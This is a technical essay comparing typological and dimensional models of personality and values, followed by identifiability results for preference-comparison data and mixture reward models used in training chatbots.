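Haslam and colleagues collected every published taxometric study they could find up to January 2020. The comparison index was available for 317 findings from 183 articles. Of these, 240 favoured a dimension, 53 favoured a type and 24 were ambiguous. The average index was 0.40. None of the 17 domains they examined clearly supported types, including those for mental disorders, which doctors routinely diagnose as present or absent.

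Only 17% of findings that used the index favoured a type, compared with 58% of the 185 findings that did not use it. After controlling for domain, Haslam and colleagues estimate that studies using the index were 4.88 times more likely to find a dimension. This is presumably a ratio of odds, because about 76% of findings with the index were dimensional, which is less than twice the roughly 42% without it. Many early discoveries of types were therefore probably artefacts of judging plots by eye.

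The contrast is even sharper for personality alone. By 2018, psychologists had published 102 taxometric articles on personality, containing 194 findings. Of the 92 findings made without simulated comparison data, 60 supported a type, compared with only 4 of the 102 made with it. Two of those four were about sexual orientation, which few psychologists would count as personality. Retesting failed to support several well-known types. For example, a study in the 1990s had found that psychopaths were a distinct class, but 23 of 24 later findings with the better method favoured a continuous dimension.

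Haslam and colleagues think it is unlikely that the tests are missing small types. Larger samples should make a small type easier to detect, but they gave slightly more dimensional results, a difference that was not significant. For mental disorders, the average index was also almost the same in clinical samples (0.401) as in community samples (0.410), even though people with the disorder are much more common in clinics.

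### Few tests of moral and political values

None of the 17 domains covers moral or political values. Few, if any, taxometric studies seem to have tested such values, or the value questionnaires and moral foundations scales that the typologies in earlier sections are based on. This gap is surprising, since data from tens of thousands of people are freely available.

The traits most closely related to values are in a mixed domain called "other individual differences", which includes racist attitudes, religious fundamentalism and interest in science. The domain as a whole was clearly dimensional. Denson, Iyer and Lickel (2010) found that explicit prejudice varies by degree, and Beller and Bosse (2017) found the same for Machiavellianism, a cynical and manipulative outlook.

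Religious fundamentalism may be an exception, since most findings about it favoured a type over continuous variation. But the supporting evidence comes from a single article, on young people in Egypt and Saudi Arabia, and no other research group has replicated it.

The general record makes it reasonable to assume by default that values also vary continuously, but it isn't direct evidence about values. Unlike personality traits, some values are learned as a set from a church, a party or a movement, which could produce more distinct groups than temperament does.

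### The dispute over four personality types

In September 2018, Martin Gerlach and three colleagues published an analysis of the Big Five personality traits (neuroticism, extraversion, openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness). Northwestern University announced "at least four distinct clusters of personality types" in *Personality types are real after all* (2018), and many newspapers repeated the claim.

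The method was more careful than most. As Ones and Wiernik, in *On “New” Personality Types*, explain, the team fitted a mixture of bell-shaped clusters to people's five trait scores, and the usual criteria favoured 13 clusters. Knowing that such criteria produce spurious clusters, the researchers made comparison data in which each trait kept its own distribution but was unrelated to the others. They then kept only the clusters whose centres were in regions denser than in the comparison data. Four remained:

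- "Average" people are close to the mean on all five traits.
- "Role models" are low on neuroticism and high on everything else.
- "Self-centred" people are high on extraversion but low on openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness.
- "Reserved" people are low on neuroticism and openness.

The team first analyzed data from 145,388 people, then checked three other datasets of between 386,000 and 576,000 people each. Live Science's *Are These Four Personality Types for Real?* reports that all of them contained the same four clusters. But according to Ones and Wiernik, only two clusters were fairly consistent across all four datasets, and the other two each appeared in three.

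The headlines went well beyond what the researchers believed. Gerlach told Live Science that the clusters aren't well separated and that "people are located all over". He compared them to lumps in pancake batter, where flour is everywhere but a bit more concentrated in some places. So the dispute was mainly about whether the clusters were real and whether to call them types.

The comparison data are a weak point because they assume the traits are unrelated. If two traits each follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.3, 30% of people will be above average on both, compared with 25% if the traits were unrelated. That region is denser than in the comparison data, even though the population varies smoothly and has no separate clusters. Ones and Wiernik attribute the lumps to correlations of this kind, which psychologists already knew about.

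Skewed, correlated traits can lead a clustering algorithm to find clusters that don't exist. In *Commentary: A robust data-driven approach identifies four personality types*, Katahira, Kunisato and colleagues (2020) simulated two such traits with a single peak and no clusters. The best-fitting mixture used seven bell curves to reproduce the skewed shape, and three of the seven passed the density test as "meaningful clusters". Correlation without skew wouldn't cause this problem, because a single tilted bell curve would fit the data perfectly. The real trait scores were also skewed and somewhat correlated, but Katahira and colleagues didn't measure how far this affected the original result, and they regard the question of types as still open.

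In *Reply to Katahira et al.*, Gerlach, Revelle and Amaral (2019) responded to an earlier version of this commentary. They agreed that skew can produce false clusters with their method, but argued that it couldn't explain everything in their data. They divided people into 32 regions by whether they scored above or below zero on each of the five traits. Three of the four types can be matched to one region each ("average" cannot), and those regions were among the five most overpopulated. Data with the same skewed traits, but no relationship between them, had far fewer people in those regions.

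This is good evidence against skew alone. But Katahira and colleagues had said that false clusters need traits that are both skewed and related, and the traits in this comparison were unrelated by construction. A fairer test would compare the real data with a single skewed distribution whose traits are as closely related as the real ones. Gerlach and colleagues write that their results rule out the dimensional view, but the results only rule out a version in which the dimensions are independent, which most psychologists who favour dimensions don't believe.

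Freudenstein, Strauch and two colleagues reanalysed one of the four datasets and found that only 42% of respondents belonged to any of the four types. Katahira and colleagues say this follows from their explanation, since only 45.5% of the people in their simulation fell into one of the three false clusters. Ulm University's *New "Matters Arising" in Nature Human Behaviour* reports that the critics urged practitioners to keep using dimensional tests. In *Reply to: Four personality types may be neither robust nor exhaustive* (2019), the original team shared the concern about using the types too early to assess people, but stood by its findings and noted that the critics accepted that the analysis had revealed four meaningful types.

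The low coverage is a serious objection to a typology but not to the existence of clusters. Gerlach and colleagues say that not everybody can or should be classified. On that view, "four types" is the wrong summary because most people fit none of them. The same might be true of value profiles, though most value typologies assign every respondent to a class.

### What people's choices can add

Researchers have also looked for types without using questionnaires. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, compared types against continuous dimensions in a study of altruism. In the study, 83 students watched four computer-controlled players choose between ways of splitting payoffs with someone else, then predicted what each player would do next. Each player gave one fixed weight to its own payoff and another to the other person's. The "selfish" player gave weight only to its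 own payoff, while the "competitive" player also gave a negative weight to the other person's.

The researchers then modelled what the students might have believed about the players. The continuous model let a player have almost any combination of the two weights, while the typological models allowed only a few combinations, such as "good" and "evil". The researchers tried every set of three or four types from a grid of 25 combinations (14,950 sets), plus a sample of sets with five or six. They scored each model by how badly it predicted the students' answers. The continuous model scored 5,811, the best typology about 8,470, and random guessing 13,272. A much coarser version of the continuous model gave similar results, so the continuous model's advantage didn't come just from its finer grid.

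This is strong evidence about how the students thought, at least in an experiment with only two motives and plenty of information about each player. It is weak evidence about whether altruism itself comes in types. The players did come in four types, but the students still reasoned as if a player could be anywhere in between. A model that started with the correct four types predicted the students less accurately than guessing did.

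Economists study the distribution of preferences more directly. They observe people choosing between, say, train tickets or electricity tariffs, and estimate how much weight each person puts on price, speed and so on. Like the Bradley–Terry model, their standard "logit" model makes a choice depend on the difference in value between the options. To allow for differences between people, they use two main extensions:

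latent-class logit: P(choices) = Σₖ πₖ · P(choices | βₖ)

mixed logit: P(choices) = ∫ P(choices | β) f(β) dβ

Here β is a person's set of weights. In the latent-class model, there are only K possible sets, with shares πₖ. In the mixed model, β varies continuously across people, with distribution f, often a bell curve for each weight. The latent-class model is a special case of the mixed model in which f consists of K spikes, so a good fit from one doesn't rule out the other.

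A latent-class model isn't necessarily simpler than a mixed logit. With six attributes, a latent-class model with four classes has 27 parameters (six weights for each class and three class shares). A mixed logit in which all six weights follow bell curves and may correlate also has 27. Latent classes are easier to describe and can represent an odd-shaped population, but they assume everyone in a class has the same weights. The mixed logit lets each person's weights differ, but the analyst has to choose the shape of the distribution of weights, and a bad choice can produce implausible results. If the weight on price follows a bell curve, for example, the model implies that some people like paying more. Economists often fit both models to the same data, and which predicts better varies from one application to the next.

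Distinct types and continuous variation are hard to tell apart because both can produce the same mean and standard deviation. Let β be the value someone places on one extra unit of green electricity, after allowing for its cost. Suppose that in one town, β follows a bell curve with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. In another, half the people have β = −0.5 and half have β = 1.5, which gives the same mean and standard deviation.

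| Offer | Town with a bell curve | Town with two types |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One unit of green electricity | 60% accept | 60% accept |
| Four units | 68% accept | 56% accept |

A researcher who offers only one unit can't distinguish the towns. With bigger offers, the results move towards the share of people whose β is positive, which is 69% in the first town and 50% in the second. So to detect types from choices, researchers need some choices with a lot at stake as well as close calls. Even then, a bell curve is only one alternative to two types, and a differently shaped distribution might also fit the second town's choices.

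### Models with both classes and dimensions

Researchers don't have to choose between the two. In a hybrid model, person i belongs to a class k but also differs from its other members:

βᵢ = μₖ + εᵢ

where μₖ is the class average and εᵢ is the person's own deviation from it. With only one class, this is an ordinary mixed logit, and with no deviations, it is a latent-class model. An analyst can fit all three versions and see which best predicts choices or answers left out of the fitting. Psychologists call the questionnaire version a factor mixture model.

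The five-class European typology already comes from a simple hybrid model, in which Magun, Rudnev and Schmidt gave each person their own elevation, uᵢ. But they assumed that everyone in a class favours openness over conservation to the same degree. Four of the five classes lie along one diagonal, so a model that let this preference vary within classes might need fewer of them. If one class with two continuous dimensions predicted new answers as well as five classes do, that would be strong evidence against types.

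The reverse result would be less conclusive, because the model usually assumes that deviations follow a bell curve and may still add classes to account for skew. The same thing happens when the BIC is used to choose the number of classes in an ordinary mixture. An analyst would want to repeat the comparison with a model that allows skewed deviations before concluding that the extra classes are real.

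Political scientists have also used mixed membership models, in which each person belongs partly to several classes. Someone might answer questions about the economy like a typical socialist and questions about the family like a typical conservative. These partial memberships resemble the mixes of archetypes in the World Values Survey studies.

### The best case for types

Much of the evidence against types is evidence against types with sharp boundaries, which the more careful defenders of types don't claim exist. Gerlach and colleagues argue that there is "a typological structure within the paradigm of personality traits", meaning that some combinations of traits are more common than others. If some combinations of values are also unusually common, knowing which ones would be useful even if many people fall between them. Describing people's values with two dimensions and a bell curve on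 each would not show which combinations these are.

Types are also easy to remember and discuss, and they can draw attention to combinations of traits that matter together. Ones and Wiernik give the example of integrity tests, which employers use to look for people who are conscientious, agreeable and low on neuroticism. But these tests score people on how closely they match the combination instead of classifying them as a match or not. A score keeps most of what is useful about a type without treating two people on either side of a cutoff as very different.

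Kerber, Roth and Herzberg (2021), in *Personality types revisited*, take a similar middle position by combining personality prototypes with dimensions. They applied three clustering methods to data from 22,820 Germans and judged the resulting prototypes partly by how they related to behaviour and health. Their literature review found no settled number of types. Among studies with more than 1,000 participants, several supported five types and others supported three or four, and one team chose three for a German sample and four for an Australian one.

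The psychologists Michael Ashton and Kibeom Lee told Live Science that sorting people into types loses most of the information in their trait scores. One "role model" might be extremely organised and only slightly kinder than average, while another might be extremely kind and only slightly more organised. Two people in a "strong social focus" class could also differ, if one cared mostly about obedience and the other about helping friends.

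There could still be a few real types among people's values, even if most people don't belong to one. The psychological types that Haslam and colleagues consider most plausible, such as problem gambling and alcohol use disorder, mostly involve specific behaviours or preferences. They speculate that such types form through learning, as a self-reinforcing pattern draws people further in. A strict religious or political movement might create a type in a similar way by rewarding members who adopt all its positions and pushing out those who accept only some. The result for religious fundamentalism fits this idea, though it needs replicating. A search for such types should probably start with committed movements within one country, using questions about their specific teachings, because broad questionnaires about security or achievement could easily miss these types.

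## Proofs of what preference comparisons can and cannot identify

A questionnaire keeps each person's answers together, so a researcher can see whether people who prize custom also prize obedience. AI developers often can't do this with their preference comparisons because anonymous comparisons, unlike annotator-linked ones, don't record which labels came from the same person. Some facts about a population are not identifiable without that link.

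A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. Finding two populations that differ in the quantity but would produce exactly the same data proves that it isn't identifiable, because no larger sample or better algorithm could tell them apart. A proof that a quantity is identifiable assumes unlimited data and a correct model of how people choose, so a real dataset may still not be enough to determine it.

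### A 50/50 vote

A 50/50 vote between a blunt reply and a gentle one could come from undecided people, two firm camps, or people who can't rank the replies but have to pick one.

Saravanan and colleagues use three quantities to prove how little the vote reveals. A person's lean is their chance of preferring the blunt reply minus their chance of preferring the gentle one, and it ranges from −1 to 1.

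- μ is the average lean.
- τ is the variance of the lean between people, which measures lasting disagreement.
- α is the average chance that someone has no preference either way.

If people without a preference choose by a fair coin flip, the share of labels for the blunt reply is (1 + μ)/2. The vote therefore determines μ, but τ and α don't appear in the formula. They can take any values that satisfy

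α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

If 70% of votes favor the blunt reply, μ = 0.4. Between 0% and 60% of the preferences could then be missing, and if none are, τ could be anywhere from 0 to 0.84. Only a unanimous vote determines both the missing share and τ.

| Population behind a 50/50 vote | τ | α | Choose differently when asked again | Abstain if allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undecided people | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
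| Two firm camps | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| People who cannot rank the replies | 0 | 1 | 50% | 100% |

The last two columns show how to recover the missing quantities. If developers ask some people the same question twice, they can compare how often two different people disagree with how often one person gives different answers. The first rate minus the second is exactly τ/2. In a population where half the people are like Ana and half are like Ben, and each person chooses their favourite 88% of the time, two random people disagree 50% of the time and one person asked twice gives different answers 21% of the time. The difference is 0.29, so τ is 0.58. An option to abstain measures α directly. Developers need both methods, because repeated questions don't separate undecided people from those who cannot rank the replies, and an abstain option doesn't separate undecided people from firm camps.

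The theorem makes no assumption about reward scores, but it assumes that each person's repeated answers are independent of one another. If people remember their first answer and want to look consistent, they will contradict themselves less often and the estimate of τ will be too high. The theorem also assumes, generously, that people with no preference choose either reply with equal probability. If they tend to pick the longer reply, even μ is wrong.

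### Four responses and two possible populations

A single question can show that people disagree, but identifying value profiles requires knowing which answers go together. *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four responses. Suppose half of one population ranks them A > B > C > D and the other half ranks them B > A > D > C, while in a second population the halves rank them A > B > D > C and B > A > C > D. Both populations split evenly on A versus B and on C versus D, but different answers go together in each.

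| | A > B > C > D and B > A > D > C | A > B > D > C and B > A > C > D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choose A over B | 50% | 50% |
| Choose C over D | 50% | 50% |
| Choose A or B over C or D | 100% | 100% |
| Of those who choose A over B, also choose C over D | 100% | 0% |

Every pair and every ranking of three gives the same result in both populations. For example, half the people in each population rank A > C > D and half rank A > D > C.

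For example, A and B could be two good answers, one blunt and one gentle, and C and D two poor ones, one reckless and one timid. Anonymous data would show that people are split on both choices, but not whether those who prefer the blunt answer also prefer the reckless one to the timid one, which is the kind of pattern a value profile is supposed to describe.

Linking two answers from the same person distinguishes the two populations. If each person chooses between A and B and then between C and D, everyone who picks A also picks C in the first population and D in the second. This still works if people make mistakes. If everyone follows their group's order 88% of the time on each question, 79% of those who pick A also pick C in the first population, compared with 21% in the second. Having each person rank all four responses also works, because the ranking includes both choices.

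### Rankings and the number of groups

To extend this to any number of groups, researchers need a model of rankings. The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices. The person picks a favourite from all the responses, then a favourite from those left, and so on. With r for the score of each response,

P(A > B > C) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B) + e^r(C)) × e^r(B) / (e^r(B) + e^r(C))

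If the exponentials of three responses' scores are 6, 3 and 1, the Plackett–Luce model ranks the responses in that order with probability 6/10 × 3/4 = 0.45. With only two responses, it is the Bradley–Terry model. A mixture of K Plackett–Luce models gives each of K groups its own scores and averages the groups' predictions, weighted by their shares of the population.

Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, prove that such a mixture is not identifiable when everyone ranks the same m responses and

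m ≤ 2K − 1

Two groups therefore require rankings of at least four responses, and eight groups, the number Schmidt and colleagues chose for Europe, require at least sixteen. Four responses are enough for two groups, and Zhao and colleagues conjecture that 2K responses are enough for any larger number of groups K.

The proof constructs pairs of populations that preference comparisons cannot distinguish. In an example with three responses, A, B and C, everyone likes B and C equally, but people differ in how much they like A.

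| | Population X | Population Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Larger group | 70% of people, who rank A first 40% of the time | 80% of people, who rank A first 60% of the time |
| Smaller group | 30% of people, who rank A first 80% of the time | 20% of people, who rank A first 20% of the time |
| A comes first | 52% | 52% |
| A comes second | 29% | 29% |
| A comes third | 19% | 19% |

B and C are equally likely to take the remaining places, so all six rankings are exactly as common in X as in Y. Yet most people in Y usually put A first, and most people in X usually don't.

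The general argument considers groups for which all the responses except A are tied. A ranking is then informative only about A's position, so m probabilities describe each group, one for each position A can take. When m is at most 2K − 1, any 2K of these lists of probabilities are linearly dependent, so some combination of them with positive and negative weights adds up to zero. Moving the lists with negative weights to the other side of the equation gives two mixtures with identical predictions. The hard part of the proof is showing that K weights can be positive and K negative, so that both mixtures have K groups.

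Zhao and colleagues point to an earlier published analysis that fitted four voting blocs to rankings of five candidates in an Irish election. With fewer than eight candidates, a different set of blocs might fit those votes equally well.

AI developers usually have thousands of responses, but each annotator compares only a few at a time. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (Zhao and Xia, 2019) shows that the same limit applies when m is the number of responses in each ranking, regardless of the total number of responses. Pairwise comparisons have m = 2, so they cannot identify even two groups.

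Li and colleagues tested the limit in a simulation. They gave each artificial response one score per group and trained a small language model to sort rankings into two, three or four groups. With three or four groups, the model did no better than guessing when the rankings were pairs, but it could recover the groups from longer rankings.

Some of this loss is unavoidable, because one comparison contains little information about who made it. Suppose three equally large groups score responses independently and always choose the higher score. Someone who knew all the scores could assign about 58% of single comparisons to the right group, compared with 33% by guessing. If the simulated groups were similar, the model fell well short of what was possible, so it presumably never learned the groups' scores. But a simulation can't prove that the scores were unidentifiable, since too little data or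 a poor training run could have produced the same result.

### Why pairs can still work in most cases

*On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that anonymous pairs can identify two Bradley–Terry groups if there are at least five responses. This is compatible with the result above because it concerns generic identifiability, which allows exceptions of measure zero. A population picked at random has zero chance of being an exception, just as a number picked at random between 0 and 1 has zero chance of being exactly 0.5. Populations X and Y are exceptions because everyone in them likes B and C exactly equally.

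With two groups, five is the smallest number of responses that gives at least as many equations as unknowns. Each pair of responses gives one equation. Four responses give six equations but seven unknowns (three score differences for each group, plus the size of one group), while five give ten equations and nine unknowns. Having enough equations does not guarantee a single solution, so Zhang and colleagues used algebraic geometry to show that there is only one, apart from swapping the groups' labels. They proved this only for two groups.

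Anonymous pairs failed to distinguish the two populations in the example with A, B, C and D because people in that example never made mistakes. Suppose instead that they follow the Bradley–Terry model, with a gap of 2 between neighbouring responses in their group's order. If the groups are A > B > C > D and B > A > D > C, A beats C in 98.2% of comparisons and beats D in 93.9%. For the other two groups, these figures are reversed. Anonymous pairs now distinguish the two populations, but only through how often people choose a response they like much less. An analyst therefore has to trust the Bradley–Terry formula for the choices that are most likely to be slips or misunderstandings.

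Generic identifiability also doesn't guarantee that a dataset of realistic size will be enough. A population close to an exception produces almost the same data as a different population, and real groups may well be close to one, since people with different values still agree about most responses. The generic result for long rankings is encouraging in theory. Zhao and colleagues show that full rankings of eight responses generically identify up to six groups, and full rankings of ten identify up to 24.

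### What standard training recovers

Developers who want one chatbot for everybody may not need to know the groups. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) argue in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that these developers should aim for the highest average score across people. Standard training on pooled comparisons instead ranks responses by Borda count, which is how often each one beats a randomly drawn alternative.

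This makes the ranking depend on which alternatives the developers happened to include. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally large groups.

| Response | Score in group 1 | Score in group 2 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If response 3 makes up 2% of the sampled alternatives, and responses 1 and 2 are equally common, training ranks response 2 above response 1. If response 3 makes up 4%, the order flips even though nobody's preferences have changed, and collecting more data would not help.

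To see how common this is, they estimated scores for political groups from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. For 306 questions (20%), a different mix of alternatives could change the Borda ranking of the answers, and for 136 it could change the winner. In half the cases, shifting less than 23% of the sampling from some answers to others was enough.

Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can recover the average score from anonymous comparisons for every population. Suppose 60% of people prefer the blunt reply by 2 points, and the other 40% prefer the gentle one by 6. The blunt reply wins 52.9% of comparisons, but the average score favours the gentle one by 1.2 points. If everyone preferred the blunt reply by about 0.12 points, it would also win 52.9%, but the average would favour it. This result does not contradict Zhang and colleagues' theorem, because Shirali and colleagues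 require a method that works for every population, including the exceptions to that theorem.

I am cautious about treating the average as the right target. In the Bradley–Terry model, someone with a utility gap of 6 between two options chooses the same one 99.8% of the time, and someone with a gap of 2 does so 88% of the time. So the average gives more weight to people who choose consistently, and they may not be the people who care most.

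Anonymous data don't reveal how much the gap between two scores varies from person to person either. Shirali and colleagues prove this for a broad class of estimators that includes most practical training methods. But if the data contain two answers from each person, the developer can train a model to predict both answers together, and use it to estimate how often one person would choose the same reply twice. In simplified form,

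variance of the score gap ≈ variance of people's choice probabilities / (slope of the Bradley–Terry curve)²

where the slope is taken at the average gap. The numerator is essentially Saravanan and colleagues' τ again, since τ is four times the variance of the choice probabilities when nobody lacks a preference.

The formula is only approximate when people differ a lot. For Ana and Ben, whose gaps are 2 and −2, the true variance is 4. Their choice probabilities have a variance of 0.145 and the slope is 0.25, which gives an estimate of about 2.3. For gaps of 0.5 and −0.5, the estimate is 0.24 and the true variance is 0.25. Two answers per person are therefore enough to show that people differ, but the estimate of how much they differ may be too low.

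Developers can identify the average if they have a label from every group on every pair. With two groups, the odds that both choose the blunt reply rather than both choosing the gentle one are e raised to the sum of the two gaps, so developers can calculate the average from only the cases where the groups agree. This requires knowing who belongs to which group, which is what a mixture model is supposed to estimate.

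### Choosing among three responses

Asking each person to pick the best of three responses instead of two can reveal more without linking any answers. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) recommends this change. Its model describes each response by known features, such as bluntness or length, and each person by a list of weights, β, on those features. A response's score for a person is the sum of its features, weighted by that person's β.

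If half of a population has weights β and half has the opposite weights, −β, their preferences cancel out on every pair, as Ana's and Ben's did. Uneven splits are also a problem, because a population with 60% of people at β and 40% at −β gives the same result on every pair as one with 20% at β and 80% indifferent.

With three options, pooling the choices of people with opposite preferences no longer makes them look indifferent. Suppose a third reply is halfway between blunt and gentle, and both Ana and Ben score it 1. Ana picks the blunt, middle and gentle replies 67%, 24% and 9% of the time, and Ben picks them 9%, 24% and 67% of the time. The middle reply gets 24% of the pooled choices, but it would get 33% if everyone were indifferent.

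We can see why by writing out the chance of choosing a response whose score is z higher than that of its tied rivals, when z is small:

one rival: 1/2 + z/4 − z³/48 + …

two rivals: 1/3 + 2z/9 + z²/27 − z³/81 − …

Averaging over people turns z into its mean and z² into a quantity that depends on the variance of z. The variance remains when there are two rivals, but drops out when there is only one because all even powers are missing.

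Chidambaram and colleagues take the full theorem from the economists Fox, Kim, Ryan and Bajari, who proved in 2012 that one choice from three or more options per person identifies the entire distribution of β. It has several conditions:

- Scores are weighted sums of known features, and people choose according to the Plackett–Luce formula.
- The features vary continuously, including around the point where all the options are alike.
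- People's weights are unrelated to the options they see.
- Extreme weights are not too common.

The result is compatible with Zhao and Xia's finding that single choices from sets of up to three responses can't always identify even two groups, because their model is less restrictive. It lets each group give every response its own score, unrelated to the others. Chidambaram and colleagues assume that a few weights per person account for choices among endlessly varied responses, which rules out most of the alternative explanations.

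| Result | Main assumptions | What the data identify |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saravanan and colleagues, anonymous votes on one pair | Forced choices are fair coin flips | Only the average lean |
| Zhao and Xia, rankings of m responses | K groups, with a separate score for every response | Not always the groups, if m ≤ 2K − 1 |
| Zhang and colleagues, anonymous pairs | Exactly two Bradley–Terry groups and at least five responses | Both groups, with rare exceptions |
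| Shirali and colleagues, anonymous pairs | At least two groups, and the method must work for every population | Not the ranking by average score |
| Chidambaram and colleagues, one choice from three per person | Scores are weighted sums of known, continuously varying features | The whole distribution of weights |

The theorem's conditions are hard to meet for chatbot responses. Nobody has a complete list of the features people care about, and the theorem doesn't cover a neural network that learns the features from the same data. The formula is also questionable. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that it assumes adding an option never changes the relative chances of choosing the others, which critics consider too restrictive. For example, if many people like to compromise, the middle reply could get 33% even in a population of Anas and Bens.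 So asking for the best of three seems an easy improvement, but I wouldn't rely on it alone to find groups.

### What several linked answers identify

Annotator-linked data need fewer assumptions about how people score responses. If everyone answers the same J comparisons, the data have the same form as a questionnaire with J yes/no items, and latent class analysis applies. Allman, Matias and Rhodes proved in 2009 that K classes are generically identifiable from such data if

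J ≥ 2⌈log₂ K⌉ + 1

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Three comparisons are therefore enough for two groups, five for three or four groups, and seven for up to eight.

Counting again shows why two comparisons per person are too few. Two yes/no answers have four possible combinations, whose shares add up to 1, so the data contain three independent numbers. A two-group model has five unknowns: the size of one group and each group's answer rate on each question. With three answers there are seven independent numbers and seven unknowns. (Two linked answers were enough in the example with A, B, C and D because we only had to decide between two given populations.)

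The proof divides the comparisons into three blocks and arranges the data in a three-way table. This table is the sum of one simple table per group, in which the blocks are unrelated. A three-way table generically can be split into such parts in only one way, whereas a two-way table can usually be split in many. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier proofs for ranking models that use this method need at least three comparisons known to come from the same group. An anonymous dataset doesn't show which comparisons come from the same group, so Zhang and colleagues needed different mathematics.

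The theorem does not assume a Bradley–Terry model, but it does assume that answers to different comparisons are statistically independent within a group. This fails if members of a group also differ by degree, and as with survey data, an analyst may then need extra groups to explain the leftover correlations. The theorem also treats the number of groups, K, as known, and it needs many people to answer the same comparisons. A developer who wants to cover many topics will prefer to give each annotator different comparisons.

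With enough answers from each person, an analyst doesn't need to group people. Chidambaram and colleagues show that a person's own weights are identifiable from pairs of responses if there are at least as many sufficiently varied pairs as features. But their proof uses the person's exact probability of choosing each response, which can't be determined from a single answer. In practice, each person would have to compare many more pairs, or the same ones repeatedly.

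### Telling groups from a continuum

None of this shows whether the groups are distinct types or parts of a continuum. Suppose that in one population, people's chances of choosing the blunt reply are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. In another, half the people choose it 21% of the time and half choose it 79% of the time. Both populations have the same average and variance, so by Saravanan and colleagues' theorem, asking everyone twice can't distinguish them. Asking three times can't either, because differences first appear with four answers per person.

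| Times a person chooses the blunt reply, out of four | Evenly spread population | Two groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20% | 19% |
| 1 | 20% | 22% |
| 2 | 20% | 17% |
| 3 | 20% | 22% |
| 4 | 20% | 19% |

Four answers per person rule out these two groups, but three suitably chosen groups would again match the evenly spread population. In general, K groups can match it exactly for up to 2K − 1 answers per person, so six groups are enough for ten answers each. An analyst can therefore reject a small number of groups, but can't use a fixed number of answers per person to one question to show that a population is continuous rather than made up of many groups.

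Some developers assume a continuous distribution from the start. In a Gaussian reward model, the score of each response follows a bell curve with its own mean and spread. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that pairwise comparisons can't fully identify this model, because doubling every mean and every spread leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. They add two labels per response, which record whether its quality exceeds a lower and a higher threshold. If a response has an 84% chance of exceeding 0 and a 50% chance of exceeding 1, its mean and spread must both be 1. The labels fix the scale, but the bell curve is still an assumption. The spread also doesn't distinguish between people who disagree with each other and people who keep changing their minds.

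In principle, Chidambaram and colleagues' three-option design can also reveal the shape of the distribution, since the theorem covers all shapes whose tails are not too heavy. But different shapes can produce almost the same choices. Let z again be the score of one response relative to two tied rivals. If half the people have z = 1 and half have z = −1, they choose that response 36.6% of the time. If z is spread evenly with the same mean and variance, they choose it 36.3% of the time, and detecting the difference reliably would take roughly 100,000 choices. If every z is tripled, the rates are 46.7% and 43.4%, and a few thousand choices would be enough to tell them apart. Chidambaram and colleagues think real preferences most likely lie on a continuum, and use a fixed number of groups as an approximation.

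## Mixture reward models tested on simulated annotators

To train a mixture reward model, a developer has to work out which annotators belong together and what each group prefers. Either task would be easy if the other were done, because the developer could train one reward model on each known group, or use known reward models to put each annotator in the group whose model best predicts their choices. Developers usually use expectation-maximisation (EM), which starts from a guess and alternates between the two tasks.

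Researchers have mostly tested these models on simulated annotators, because they can then check the recovered groups against the right answer.

### Expectation-maximisation

The developer chooses K, starts with K slightly different reward models, and repeats two steps:

1. For each annotator, calculate the chance of belonging to each group, given the choices they made.
2. Retrain each reward model on all the comparisons, counting each annotator in proportion to their chance of belonging to that group.

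The procedure ends when the memberships stop changing. Let Lᵢₖ be the probability that reward model k gives to all of annotator i's choices together, which is the product of the Bradley–Terry probabilities. The chance that annotator i belongs to group k is then

γᵢₖ = πₖ · Lᵢₖ / (π₁ · Lᵢ₁ + … + π_K · Lᵢ_K)

where πₖ is the share of group k, which the developer updates to the average of γᵢₖ over all annotators. This is the same use of Bayes's theorem as in the questionnaire example near the start.

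Suppose Ana and Ben each compare a blunt reply with a gentle one on eight prompts. Ana picks the blunt reply seven times and Ben picks it once. The developer sets K = 2 and starts with two models that are both close to 50/50. Model 1 gives the blunt reply a 55% chance of being picked, and model 2 gives it 45%. Ana's choices are 3.3 times as probable under model 1 as under model 2, so she has a 77% chance of belonging to group 1.

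| Round | Model 1's chance of "blunt" | Ana's chance of being in group 1 | Model 1 after retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 55% | 77% | 70% |
| 2 | 70% | 99.4% | 87% |
| 3 | 87% | Over 99.9% | 87.5% |

Ben's figures mirror Ana's, and after three rounds each person has a reward model of their own.

This works only because the developer knows which eight choices are Ana's. With anonymous labels, EM treats each label as coming from a different annotator. A vote for the blunt reply then has a 55% chance of belonging to group 1, a vote for the gentle reply has a 45% chance, and the retrained model 1 still gives the blunt reply 55%. The procedure returns the developer's starting guess, and would have done the same if that guess had been 70% or 95%, so its output is not evidence about the two groups.

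The starting point can matter even when answers are linked. Two models that start out identical will stay identical, and EM can settle on a solution that no small change improves even though a better one exists, so analysts often run EM from several starting points.

### What each design assumes about people

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses the strictest design, which puts each person in exactly one group. Its "hard" version of EM assigns each annotator to the best-fitting reward model, much as k-means assigns each point to the nearest centre. The method then trains the chatbot to raise the score of whichever group is currently worst off. If there are nine people like Ana for every one like Ben, the blunt reply has the highest average score (1.8), but this rule selects the middling reply, which both give 1.5.

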